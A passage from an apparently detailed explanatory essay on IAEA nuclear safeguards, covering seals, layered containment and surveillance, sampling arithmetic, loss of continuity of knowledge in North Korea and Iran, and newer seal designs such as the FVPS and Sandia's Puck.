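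Averaging over ten seconds also makes brief interference harder to detect. By the researchers' formula, with the lower error and the same false-alarm rate, the average would fall below the alarm threshold only if the best possible imitation lasted more than about six seconds. They suggest a higher threshold or a shorter sample, but either would raise the false-alarm rate unless the equipment also improved.

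The seal can also detect light taking a different route, because a change of about 0.3 millimetres in the length of the loop lowers E to 0.5. But in a real plant, a temperature difference of ten degrees between two one-kilometre fibres would change the round trip by about 20 millimetres, so the seal would need continual adjustment. The experiment used 20-metre fibres in a laboratory, and even there the polarisation controls drifted.

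Williams and colleagues demonstrated a way to make the signal in the fibre much harder to fake. They did not show that anyone had spoofed the IAEA's existing electronic seals. Their seal would still need a secure box for its source and detectors, and would depend on how the fibre was attached to the container.

### Seals in the operator's hands

Electronic seals let inspectors delegate some of their work to facility staff. Under the 2011 manual, the operator or the state authority could attach an EOSS if an inspector verified it before anyone detached it. The log would show when the loop had closed and whether it had opened since. Operators could also remove seals that inspectors had applied, and the inspectors would read the log later. But according to *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017), a Sandia report, agency practice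 did not allow operators to both attach and remove a seal.

This restriction is justified because if the operator's staff both applied and removed a seal, no inspector would see it on the container. The seal's log could be genuine even if the seal had been on a different container. Cameras can help, and Richter describes operators sealing spent-fuel casks under surveillance with electronic seals linked to the video system. But the recording is useful only if it shows the seal that is sending the data and the cask that the operator declared, so the cask needs its own reliable tag.

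Sandia was studying the question for Sweden, which plans to bury its spent fuel. An encapsulation plant will put the fuel into canisters and ship them to the repository in transport casks, roughly daily for several decades. Under existing practice, an inspector would have to be continuously present at at least one of the two sites. In *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal of Spent Nuclear Fuel*, Finch, Chernikova and colleagues (2018) thought that operators would almost certainly have to apply and remove the seals themselves.

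Burial also prevents inspectors from resolving doubts about a seal in the usual way, by measuring the material again. If the plant made 200 shipments a year for 40 years and one seal in a thousand gave an ambiguous result, eight shipments would be in doubt. Inspectors could manage that number if they learned of each problem while the canister was still above ground, but after burial they might never be able to resolve it. The seals would therefore have to be reliable and quick to check, and Finch and colleagues suggested that each cask might need two independent seals.

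*Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent Fuel Transportation Casks* (2018), another Sandia report, warned that seals attached to the outside of existing casks might not provide enough assurance. It considered combining seals with detectors or with a method of checking the canister itself, and set out criteria for building seals into the casks. That kind of change had come too late for the storage covers at Mayak.

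## 1980s to 2026: additional layers, spot checks and recovery

Inspectors can check a sealed container for missing material without relying on the seal, by opening the container and measuring its contents. They lack the resources to do this everywhere, so the IAEA combines occasional measurements with material accounts, cameras and unpredictable visits. If a state defeats a seal, one of these other measures may still expose the theft. How much protection these measures add depends mainly on whether a single trick or accident could disable several of them at once.

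### Accounts and cameras

Material accountancy works like a stocktake. The operator adds what has arrived to the opening inventory, subtracts what has left, and compares the result with what is there at the end. In its 2001 safeguards glossary, the IAEA writes the difference, or "material unaccounted for", as

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the inventory at the beginning, X the increases, Y the decreases, and PE the inventory at the end. In a store of sealed drums, MUF should be zero. If the store starts with 100 drums, receives 20 and ships 15, it should end with 105, and a count of 104 needs an explanation. In a plant that handles powder or liquid, measurement errors and residues in the equipment make some discrepancy normal, and the agency has to judge whether it is too large to be innocent.

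A state can evade the count by emptying a drum and leaving it in place. The accounting records still balance, and the IAEA acknowledges in its 2022 glossary that inspectors can detect this only by measuring the drum themselves.

Cameras can record the removal itself. According to the course material from Sandia National Laboratories, the interval between pictures must be shorter than the fastest possible removal, and two pictures of a moving item are needed to show its direction. Cameras work best in storage areas where little happens, because in a busy area ordinary work can look like a removal.

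Cameras also fail. Sokolski, in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, cites an internal IAEA audit of May 2005 on cameras that had blacked out for more than 30 hours on 12 occasions in six years. The agency learned of the blackouts only when inspectors collected the recordings, every 90 days. Sokolski, who runs an American nonproliferation centre, is a critic of the agency, but the designers of RECOVER had set out to solve this same problem in 1976. Newer equipment can regularly report its condition to the agency, so a fault need not go unnoticed for three months.

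### Dual containment and surveillance

In 1987 the agency began to write uniform rules for its inspections. Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls serving as technical secretary of the project, which took three years. From 1991 the resulting Safeguards Criteria specified what inspectors had to do at each facility before the agency could draw a conclusion about it. Larrimore reported in 1993 that experience with dual containment and surveillance ("dual C/S") had been positive. Random checks on material moving between plants in the same country came into use more slowly.

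The IAEA defines single and dual C/S by how devices cover diversion paths, the routes by which a state might plausibly remove material. Under single C/S, at least one device covers each path, and the agency may add a similar device as a backup in case the first breaks down. Under dual C/S, each path is covered by two devices that must be functionally independent and "not subject to a common tampering or failure mode". The agency's examples are two different types of seal, or seals plus surveillance. It normally uses dual C/S where the material is hard to re-measure, to increase confidence in the result and re-measure less often.

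The agency's own examples may not meet this strict condition. Two different seals on one lid protect against an attack that works on only one of the designs, but a hole cut in the back of the container bypasses both. A seal and a camera are a better pair, because anyone cutting through a cask has to do it in view of the camera. But the camera needs light, and the host state controls the lighting. If the same design of seal protects both the cask and the camera housing, a technique that defeats that design could also defeat both measures.

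### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a seal has a probability p1 of revealing a theft, a camera p2, and so on. If the measures fail independently of each other, the chance that they all miss the theft is the product of their separate chances of missing it. The chance that at least one of them detects it is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn).

Layers are attractive because several mediocre measures can add up to a good one. If a seal would reveal 70 percent of thefts, a camera 60 percent and a re-measurement programme 50 percent, the three together would miss 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6 percent, and detect 94 percent. These figures are invented, since the agency never found a satisfactory way to measure the real ones.

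The formula overstates the chance of detection when the measures share a weakness. The chance that two measures both miss a theft is the chance that the first misses it, multiplied by the chance that the second misses it when the first has. For two seals of the same design that would each reveal 80 percent of attacks, the formula gives 96 percent. But if the other 20 percent of attacks all use one technique that works on every seal of that design, anyone who can defeat one seal can defeat both. The second seal then adds cost, but detection stays at 80 percent.

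A shared weakness also limits what further layers can achieve. Let c be the probability that the state has some way of disabling all the measures together, such as an accomplice in Vienna who can alter the records. Then

P = (1 − c) × [1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)].

If c is 20 percent, detection in the example drops from 94 percent to 75 percent, and no number of extra layers could raise it above 80 percent. Adding a fourth measure that catches half of all thefts would raise it only to 78 percent. Halving c, the shared weakness, to 10 percent would raise it to 85 percent without another layer.

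Bean and colleagues proposed combining measures by taking a weighted average of the confidence that each one provides. They call this a significant simplification, partly because of common failure modes. Adding a measure can also lower the average. If an inspector is 90 percent confident in a seal and 50 percent confident in a camera, the equally weighted average is 70 percent. Treating them as independent layers would give 95 percent. The average may be useful as an index of how well a monitoring system is working, but it is not a probability of detection.

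### Sagan's objection

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guarding nuclear sites, that extra layers of security can make a system less secure. A new guard might be an insider who helps thieves. Guards who know that colleagues are also watching may become less careful, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks. The insider risk rises with the number of guards. If each guard has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt, and one corrupt guard is enough to let thieves in, the risk with ten guards is nearly 10 percent.

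Much of the argument applies to safeguards, although seals can't be bribed. Each additional device requires technicians, contractors, software and keys, any of which a host state might exploit. A technician who knows that a camera covers the same cask may examine its seal less closely. The worry about overconfidence applies most directly, because one purpose of dual C/S is to let the agency re-measure less often. If the two devices share an unnoticed weakness, the agency has reduced the one check that would have exposed it.

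The usual reply is that these are faults of badly designed redundancy, and that Sagan himself was arguing for thinking more carefully about layers, not for relying on one. The agency can have different people review the seal and the camera footage. Its rules for dual C/S require a satisfactory result from both devices, so a reviewer cannot justify passing a doubtful seal because the camera recorded nothing unusual. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of careless staff, but it answers the point about re-measurement only if the agency keeps measuring some randomly chosen sealed material even when every device gives a satisfactory result.

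### Re-measuring a random sample

Suppose a store holds 200 sealed containers and the state has emptied 10 of them, defeating the seals so well that no examination would reveal the tampering. Inspectors choose 40 containers at random, open them and measure the contents.

The probability that all ten emptied containers escape selection is

(160/200) × (159/199) × (158/198) × … × (151/191) ≈ 0.10.

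Each fraction is the chance that another emptied container is among the 160 the inspectors do not measure, given that the earlier ones were. So the inspectors have about a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one emptied container, although they measure only a fifth of the store. The agency's approximate sampling formula gives a slightly larger sample of 42 containers.

Re-measurement works even against a method that defeats every seal in the store, because a measurement does not depend on the seal.

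The 90 percent is only a *selection probability*, the chance that the sample includes an emptied container. The IAEA distinguishes this from the *identification probability*, the chance that measuring the container then shows that something is wrong. The example assumes that re-measurement always detects an emptied container.

A clever state would exploit this difference by taking a tenth of the material from each of 100 containers instead of emptying ten. The sample would then almost certainly include some of the 100, but a quick radiation check might not reveal that a container was 10 percent short. The IAEA therefore distinguishes gross defects, where most or all of the material is gone, from partial defects and from "bias" defects, where only a small fraction is missing. Inspectors test many of the sampled containers with a quick method and a few with a slow, exact one.

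Sampling is weakest when a few containers hold a lot of material. If the state needed to empty only two of the 200, a sample of 40 would have a 36 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it needed to empty only one, the chance would be 20 percent. Large casks are therefore poor candidates for spot checks. Casks of spent fuel are also among the hardest items to open and measure, so in practice the agency has to rely on dual C/S for them.

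### Unpredictable visits

Inspectors can also choose their dates at random. This helps them catch misuse of a plant that leaves only temporary evidence, such as enriching uranium above the declared level. Suppose the operator needs 30 days to misuse the plant and restore it. If inspectors come every 90 days on dates the operator knows, the operator can finish between visits. If they come on four random days in the year, they have about a 29 percent chance of arriving at least once during those 30 days. Twelve random visits would raise the chance to about 64 percent.

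Random inspection dates are less useful if the agency has to announce them. Under the standard agreement, inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and at least a week's notice elsewhere. The agreement also lets the agency make some routine inspections without notice, but Sokolski's conclusion that inspections are "hardly 'surprising'" is fair for most visits.

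Even in an unannounced inspection, inspectors are delayed by having to get through the gate. Sandia built a video system for the joint inspectorate of Brazil and Argentina because up to two hours could pass between the announcement of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival at the place they wanted to see. The cameras took pictures in quick succession to cover that period.

At plants that make reactor fuel, the agency combines short-notice inspections with a "mailbox", to which the operator submits production and shipping data almost as soon as they are available. The operator has to commit to these figures before it knows whether inspectors will come and compare them with what is at the plant. An operator might also try to deceive inspectors by borrowing material from another plant so that they count it twice. The agency can prevent this by inspecting both plants at about the same time.

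### The risk that remains

Even with all these measures, some chance of undetected cheating remains, and the agency plans for it. Its three common levels of random verification correspond to detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent. At the lowest level, a cheat would probably escape that check, and the agency relies on other measures or on deterrence.

The lower the risk already is, the more measurements it takes to reduce it further. In the store of 200 containers, the agency's formula requires 42 measurements for a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one of the ten emptied containers, and 74 for a 99 percent chance. To be certain, inspectors would have to measure 191 containers, leaving only nine unmeasured. Going from 99 percent to certainty therefore takes another 117 measurements.

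The IAEA's resources are limited. According to the IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022), inspectors spent 14,600 days in the field in 2021, or about 11 days for each facility or other location under safeguards, and at least two inspectors usually go together. OTA noted in the mid-1990s that member states had held the agency's budget to zero real growth since 1985. By Sokolski's figures, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 in 2019, while the verification budget rose from about $70 million to $160 million, before allowing for inflation. The workload has clearly grown faster than the budget, though by less than these figures suggest, because two tonnes in the same vault do not take twice as long to inspect as one.

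The agency also accepts some missed diversions to avoid false accusations. When it tests whether a discrepancy in the accounts is too large to be innocent, it generally sets the threshold so that only about 1 percent of honest accounts would fail. A lower threshold would catch more diversions but raise more false alarms. Sokolski recommends tolerating a false-alarm rate above 5 percent.

Detection can also come too late. A state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components within ten days, but Sokolski gives the agency's current detection goal for it as one month. He therefore wants the agency to distinguish material that it can safeguard from material that it can only monitor. Late detection still has some value, since other governments may be able to respond before the state has built an arsenal, but the prospect of being caught a month later may not deter the state.

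OTA thought some of this uncertainty was unavoidable, because inspectors can never prove that a state has kept the rules, though they may be able to prove that it has broken them.

### When a seal is broken, missing or inconclusive

The procedure for a failed seal, as the agency's two glossaries describe it, runs roughly as follows:

1. If someone has broken a seal, or may have to break one in an emergency, the state notifies the agency by the fastest means available.
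2. Inspectors classify the result. It is "acceptable" if the device worked as specified, its data match the operator's declarations, and there is no sign of tampering. A broken seal or a failure of the plant's lighting can make it "not acceptable". An ordinary activity that the operator declared in advance can make it "inconclusive".
3. They check the other measures. Under dual C/S, both devices must give an acceptable result.
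4. If necessary, they "freeze" the material by isolating it until they can measure it.
5. They count and measure the material again. If they find a container with something missing, they draw a further sample.
6. If the state's explanations or the access it allows are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection. If the state refuses, the agency's board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

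A missing seal leads to the same re-measurement as a broken one, because in either case the agency no longer knows what has happened to the container.

Bean and colleagues think the rule for dual C/S is too rigid, because the agency loses all confidence in the pair when one device fails. They propose reducing confidence by degrees, which would save work after trivial failures. But the agency would also have to trust the surviving device alone, in a place where it had decided that one device was not enough.

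Inspectors can completely restore continuity of knowledge by re-measuring a container if they know what it held before. For example, if a drum held ten kilograms last year and holds the same ten kilograms today, what happened to the seal hardly matters. Re-measurement cannot restore continuity for a factory that has been running unobserved, because measuring the current stock does not show how much the factory made or where the rest went.

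The procedure also assumes that the state will let inspectors in, and North Korea and Iran are the clearest tests of that assumption. Larrimore, who defends the Safeguards Criteria, concedes that they suited states that wanted to keep their promises but were not enough for states under serious suspicion.

### North Korea from 2002

Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea stopped its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the shutdown with seals and cameras. The sealed items included about 8,000 used fuel rods with enough plutonium for several bombs. The agreement collapsed in late 2002, and that December North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

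The seals had worked as alarms. The agency knew within days that it could no longer vouch for the rods, and its board referred the case to the Security Council in February. But the procedure could go no further, because nobody could measure the rods again. North Korea extracted plutonium from them and tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006.

Inspectors returned to North Korea in July 2007 under a new deal. They confirmed that the reactor and the associated plants had shut down, and they installed new seals and cameras. These measures let the agency monitor those buildings from then on, but did not show how much plutonium the country had made in the four and a half years inspectors were away, or where it was. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, which might have helped, but the two sides never agreed on how to verify them. North Korea expelled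 the inspectors again in April 2009. The next year it showed visiting American scientists a uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon that no inspector had seen.

The seals of 1994 preserved what the agency knew about North Korea's fuel rods, but they could not close an older gap in that knowledge. In 1992 the agency had found that North Korea was hiding information about how much plutonium it had already produced. The radioactivity of the fuel in the reactor held a record of how the reactor had run, which might have settled the question. But in 1994, before the seals were applied, North Korea unloaded the fuel without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed.

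### Iran from 2021

Iran reduced the agency's access in stages. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and barred them from its workshops for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. For a time Iran let the agency's cameras keep recording in the workshops but withheld the recordings. It removed the cameras in June 2022.

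Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there. In its June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kilograms of this and calculated the rest from information supplied by Iran and the plants' past operating records. It usually counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further.

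Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, the United States joined in nine days later, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. In July 2025 Iran suspended cooperation with the agency by law. It agreed in September on steps for resuming inspections, but declared the agreement void in November. On 29 January 2026 the agency warned that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted its declared material. Iran replied that the attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In a February report quoted in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*, the agency called on Iran to address the loss of continuity of knowledge "with the utmost urgency". The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

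The agency's remaining evidence comes largely from commercial satellite images. In early 2026 these showed regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The images are a valuable extra layer because Iran cannot cut them off by barring inspectors, but they do not show whether the vehicles are carrying uranium.

Bomb damage explains only part of the loss. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities, and the agency confirmed that the June 2025 attacks had left 13 of them unharmed. Three of the 13 are units of the Bushehr power station, which inspectors visited in June 2026. Inspectors had no access to the other ten in the period that the June report covers. Murphy reports that, as of November, Bushehr was the only place the agency had inspected in the previous quarter. In its report of 13 November, the agency urged Iran to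 consider "incremental steps" towards inspections, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* in Hürriyet Daily News.

One of the gaps concerns a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that the agency has never visited. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to go there the next day, but the bombing started that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the November report as saying that the agency does not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it contains nuclear material.

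How much the agency could recover if Iran opened everything tomorrow would depend on what it knew before.

| Subject | Last baseline | What full access could establish | What might stay unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel at Bushehr | 2026 inspections | Whether the declared fuel is still there | Little |
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | Estimate for 13 June 2025, mostly verified | How much remains, and where | Whether any missing material was destroyed, buried or diverted |
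| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | None | Its location and present contents | What happened there earlier |
| Centrifuges | February 2021, before Iran closed the workshops | How many Iran presents for counting | Whether it has others elsewhere |

The uranium is the most urgent problem and one of the more recoverable. It can be measured, and the agency has a good figure to compare the result with. If inspectors found all 440.9 kilograms, they could restore most of what they had lost. The bombing makes a shortfall harder to interpret, because Iran could blame the attacks and inspectors might not be able to prove otherwise. The centrifuges are the worse long-term problem. Inspectors could look for inconsistencies in Iran's purchases and production records, but Iran held those records throughout.

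Even with perfect seals, the agency could not force its way into a site. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, by a nuclear specialist at the British defence institute, explains that the agency can report noncompliance and its board can refer it to the Security Council, but that the agency has neither the mandate nor the capacity to enforce compliance physically. The article also takes seriously the Iranian president's question about what guarantee Iran would have against further attacks if it cooperated.

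### Secret defeats

Both countries openly ended monitoring. A state that secretly defeated a seal would leave no comparable record, so these cases provide no evidence about how often that has happened. The Los Alamos tests provide none either, because they examined only what attackers could do.

Random re-measurement could provide some evidence. Suppose inspectors opened 1,000 randomly chosen containers whose seals had passed examination, measured the contents accurately, and found nothing missing. They could then be 95 percent confident that material was missing from fewer than 0.3 percent of all such containers. The agency does not appear to publish such a count. Even that result would not rule out cheating, because 0.3 percent of the 27,900 seals the agency verified in 2021 is more than 80 seals, and a state might need to defeat only a few.

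## 2018 to 2026: replacing the metal cup seal

In mid-2020 the IAEA publicly asked inventors for ideas to improve the metal cup seal, which it had used for about half a century. It was still distributing and checking more than 15,000 of these seals a year (IAEA 2020). It wanted to know whether new materials or methods could let inspectors authenticate a seal in the field without breaking it, or make signs of tampering more obvious. The director of its technical services division called the old seal "low cost, secure and reliable" and said the agency hoped to "broaden our range of passive sealing methods". Two years later the agency had its own new design, the Field Verifiable Passive Seal (FVPS), and planned to replace every metal cup seal with it. There is little evidence that the laboratory teams that had spent years defeating seals prompted the change.

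### Forty requirements

The agency issued about 40 requirements for the new seal. According to *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024), each seal needed an identifying feature that inspectors could measure but nobody could reproduce. Nobody should be able to remove the wire and put it back undetected, and the seal's body had to reveal tampering. Inspectors had to be able to check the seal in place, with few tools. The seal also had to survive a fall of 1.2 metres, being stepped on, and up to three years at temperatures from −50 to +150 °C. The wire had to stay in the seal under a constant load of 30 kilograms.

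These demands conflict. Enders, Baird and colleagues (2021), writing from inside the agency in *The Process Of Developing A New Passive Seal For Safeguards Use*, said it had to balance cost, security and usability. They hoped that checking seals in the field would make inspectors' work more timely and might save money. They also expected resistance, because the old seal had become "so ingrained into the culture of Safeguards".

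The metal cup seal was cheap to make, but checking it took a lot of work. Smartt, the Sandia researcher, told Nuclear Engineering International that examining returned seals required about two staff. If two people examined the 17,000 passive seals of 2021, each had to check nearly 40 every working day, or one about every 12 minutes, while a host state might have had three years to prepare a forgery.

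### The Field Verifiable Passive Seal

The new seal is made of aluminium and polycarbonate, a tough plastic, instead of copper and brass. It has no battery and needs no maintenance, and inspectors can fit it without tools. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces, along with other, unspecified features meant to reveal tampering.

Wagman explains that inspectors carry a handheld reader with its own software and a special lens and light. After attaching a seal, an inspector enters its location and takes three reference photographs, which go to headquarters with the other details. On a later visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the new pictures with the old ones. The reader also records who attached and checked the seal, and when, which staff used to track by hand. The IAEA's annual report for 2024 includes a photograph of an iPhone version of the reader.

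An inspector who finds a suspect seal can now question the operator and isolate the material before leaving. With the metal cup seal, the agency might not discover a forgery until the seal reached Vienna, a delay that American auditors noted in 1984. Comparing photographs should also be less subjective than feeling a seal for irregularities.

Checking a seal in place may be less secure than removing it. Technicians in Vienna cut open metal cup seals to examine them, but an inspector cannot do that to a seal that will stay on the door, so a forgery might need to survive only a close look from outside. Each check of a metal cup seal also used it up, so the host state never had the same seal for longer than one interval between inspections. If inspectors leave an FVPS in place after a satisfactory check, the state can keep trying to defeat it. The agency could recover some of the old protection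 by taking a few randomly chosen seals back to the laboratory.

Anyone who could alter the reference photographs or the reader's software might be able to get a forged seal accepted. Part of this danger already existed with the metal cup seals, because the agency relied on stored photographs of their solder.

According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Verification*, a chapter of its annual report for 2022, agency staff went from a concept to an authorised seal in 12 months, with considerable financial and technological support from an unnamed member state. Richter had estimated that developing a custom safeguards device took at least four to five years. The agency's staff assessed thousands of variations and tested some to destruction.

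At the public demonstration in 2022, the project's manager at the IAEA called the new seal "more secure", and the annual report attributed the improvement to etched patterns that nobody could replicate without detection. Neither gave test results. Under the agency's authorisation rules, an outside body should have assessed the seal for vulnerabilities, but such assessments are confidential. There is good public evidence that the FVPS is easier to use, but little, beyond the agency's own statements, that it is harder to defeat.

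The agency deployed "several" of the new seals in 2022 and planned to expand their use in 2023. In July 2024 the IAEA wrote that the FVPS "is starting to replace" the metal cup seal. A year later, the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reported that the agency "continues to gradually replace" the old design, so both designs were still in use three years after the launch. Neither statement included the number of seals replaced.

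A new seal does not detect an intruder who goes through the container wall, a problem the agency has been working on separately. In 2024 inspectors in Canada used a laser mapping system to verify spent fuel casks. By the end of that year the agency had installed "laser curtains", which detect anyone entering a storage area, at five facilities in four countries. It presents the curtains as an alternative to sealing every cask.

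### Did the seal tests cause the change?

The evidence for a connection is circumstantial. Johnston's team had defeated seals in nuclear use, and the agency had known of the team's work since the 1990s. In 2020 the agency asked for more obvious signs of tampering, as it might have done if it had accepted the criticism.

But the agency's public reasons were mainly practical. It wanted faster results, less paperwork and fewer seals travelling to Vienna. The complaint about slow checking also predated the Los Alamos team. In its annual report for 2022, the agency singled out seals in hard-to-reach places as the ones it especially wanted to replace. If it had been worried chiefly about a defeat, it would more likely have singled out the seals on the most sensitive material.

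The slow pace of replacement is further evidence that the agency had not learned of an attack that worked on every metal cup seal and went undetected in the examination in Vienna. Such an attack would have given it a strong reason to withdraw the design quickly, but it was still replacing the seals gradually in 2025. A secret defeat remains possible, since a sudden withdrawal would have revealed the weakness, and the agency might have relied on cameras and re-measurement in the meantime.

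Researchers at Sandia, which was developing its own replacement, gave a different reason for change, close to the profession's rule of thumb about limiting the life of a seal design. White and colleagues added that an adversary who has found a weakness can exploit it for as long as the design stays in use. They noted that the metal cup seal had been in use for more than 45 years and gave this as a reason to look for a successor. Smartt, in *Puck and Puck/SAW Loop Seals (Final Report)*, also recommended replacing types of seal periodically. This precautionary argument would hold even if nobody had ever defeated a metal cup seal.

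At most, the public record supports the claim that vulnerability research helped make the age of a seal design seem like a problem. It does not show that a particular test result led the agency to act. Convenience and cost are enough to explain the decision, but not why the agency put up with the same inconvenience for so long. Enders and colleagues pointed to one possible reason, that advances in materials and technology had only recently made new features possible.

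### How often to change a design

A simple calculation illustrates Sandia's argument. If adversaries had a 2 percent chance each year of finding a class break, and nobody noticed when they did, they would have a 64 percent chance of finding one over 50 years and a 26 percent chance over 15 years. On average, the design would be broken for 37 percent of a 50-year life and 14 percent of a 15-year one. The 2 percent is invented, but the advantage of changing designs does not depend on the exact figure.

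The benefit of replacing seal designs regularly depends on how quickly an adversary can defeat the new one. The Los Alamos team had often thought of an attack within minutes. If a determined state could defeat a new seal within months, retiring it after 15 years would make little difference. Regular replacement helps most with designs that are already hard to defeat, so it is no substitute for testing them.

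Changing seal designs has drawbacks. The agency has to authorise the new seal, retrain its inspectors and run two systems side by side for years. Its technicians have handled so many metal cup seals that they know what ordinary wear looks like, and they initially lack that experience with a new design.

Electronic seals get replaced more often because their parts go out of date. The agency began to withdraw VACOSS after about 15 years, and in 2022 it authorised a successor to EOSS, the Active Universal Asymmetric Seal, citing its life-cycle cost. By mid-2025 that seal was in use at eight facilities in four countries. Nothing comparable forced the agency to retire its stamped brass seal, which is passive and could stay in service for decades until someone decided that it was too old.

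Replacing a metal cup seal with an FVPS would not reveal that a state had already emptied the container undetected. Unless inspectors also measured the contents, they could seal an empty container without knowing it.

### Puck, a seal that bruises

Sandia developed its own seal, called Puck, while the IAEA was working on the FVPS. Sandia used the agency's published requirements as a guide, although the agency was not its customer. Puck is a clear plastic disc 30 millimetres across and 15 millimetres thick, full of coloured specks that turn black if air gets in.

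The active ingredient is L-DOPA, a chemical that the human body uses to make the pigment melanin. In an alkaline solution, L-DOPA reacts with oxygen and irreversibly turns dark brown. Sandia's team used a kitchen blender to chop up coloured water beads, which are made of the absorbent material in nappies, then soaked the pieces in the solution. They mixed the pieces with silicone, which holds them in place but lets oxygen through, and sealed everything inside an airtight 3D-printed shell. Because the pieces settle at random, each Puck has its own pattern, which inspectors can compare with a photograph.

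If someone drills into the shell, air enters and a dark stain spreads from the hole. Corbin, one of the developers, told Nuclear Engineering International that the change can become visible within an hour and is very easy to see within a day. A camera watching the store might pick it up long before the next inspection.

The wire was harder to deal with because it has to pass through the shell without letting air in, yet pulling it out has to let air in. The team first planned to hold it with an adhesive that hardened under ultraviolet light. *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (Smartt, Corbin and colleagues, 2023), a presentation given while the work was under way, reported that the adhesive would not bear the load the IAEA required. The finished prototype grips the wire with small teeth, like a cable tie. If someone tugs hard enough, a hollow cone inside collapses and air gets in. Four rubbery plugs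 close the points where the wire enters and leaves.

This partly answers Johnston's complaint that an intruder can repair the evidence on a conventional seal. An intruder who fills a hole still cannot turn the beads back to their original colours. Replacing the whole seal would mean copying a random three-dimensional pattern. Puck has no battery and, unlike the anti-evidence seals, no secret that can leak.

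### False alarms

White and colleagues assembled 83 Pucks in an oxygen-free box. One changed colour without any tampering after it left the box, and four more did so when the team inserted the wires. The team then tested how well the rest would withstand field conditions.

| Test | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drops | 1, 2 and 3 metres | No sign of damage |
| Crushing | Up to 350 pounds of force | No sign of damage |
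| Temperature | −30 to 70 °C for up to four days | No change up to 40 °C, darkening at 55 and 70 °C |
| Ultraviolet light | Up to 500 hours, on and off | Similar darkening |
| Radiation | Eight Pucks near a neutron source for 12 days | Those touching the source went almost black, those 6 to 8 inches away looked normal |

The mechanical results comfortably exceeded the agency's requirements, but the temperature test fell far short of the required three years between −50 and +150 °C. Most of the darkened Pucks still turned black when the team drilled into them. The ones that had touched the radiation source were already too dark to show a change, so an inspector could not have told whether anyone had tampered with them.

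Pucks also darkened at room temperature, but more slowly. To find the cause, the team built 85 pucks, five of each of 17 designs, according to the paper. The slides for the conference talk, *Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White 2024), give five of each of 14 designs, which would make 70. The slides report five false alarms after three days and about 20 after 128 days, which is about 24 percent of the seals if there were 85, or 29 percent if there were 70. Others had darkened noticeably by then.

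That rate would be unworkable for seals that may stay in place for three years. A thousand Pucks would produce well over 200 false alarms in the first four months, and the agency would have to investigate each one or start ignoring them. A state that had opened a container could blame a black seal on age. The rate would probably be higher for usable loop seals, because some of the test seals had no plugs. Only these still looked fresh after four months, and they can't be used as loop seals because a wire cannot pass through them.

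White and colleagues traced the problem to the plugs. The printed rubber became hard and brittle over several months, and they suspect that it also became porous enough to let in traces of air. They planned to try other kinds of rubber and thought that thicker plugs might delay the ageing but not prevent it. White's slides suggest that the ageing might help to identify a seal because it would be hard to counterfeit, although a pattern that keeps changing is harder to compare with a photograph taken years earlier.

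Puck's designers ran the published tests, mainly to find out whether the seal would survive and whether it would react to a drill or a pulled wire. They did not try to get into it without causing a stain, as the Los Alamos team would have done, so the tests do not show how hard Puck would be to defeat.

Sandia and Oak Ridge National Laboratory also worked on a larger version containing a chip that inspectors can read from a distance. The chip identifies the seal and monitors its wire. This version is intended for dry stores of spent fuel, where checking many seals at close range takes time and exposes inspectors to radiation.

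### Replaying random tests

The agency also leaves radiation detectors and other instruments in the host state's buildings, and often relies on seals to protect them. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) assume that a host state can defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected, and propose testing the instrument itself.

The method comes from software engineering, where "fuzzing" means feeding a program random inputs to see what goes wrong. Before the host state gets access to a detector, inspectors run it through a secret sequence of random settings and record the results. When they get it back, they repeat the sequence. If the new results differ by more than chance would explain, something in the detector has changed.

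Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched detector never gives exactly the same reading twice. The detector sorts gamma rays by energy into 1,024 channels and counts the rays in each. To compare two such sets of counts, x and y, the researchers calculate

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (xj − yj)² / (xj + yj)

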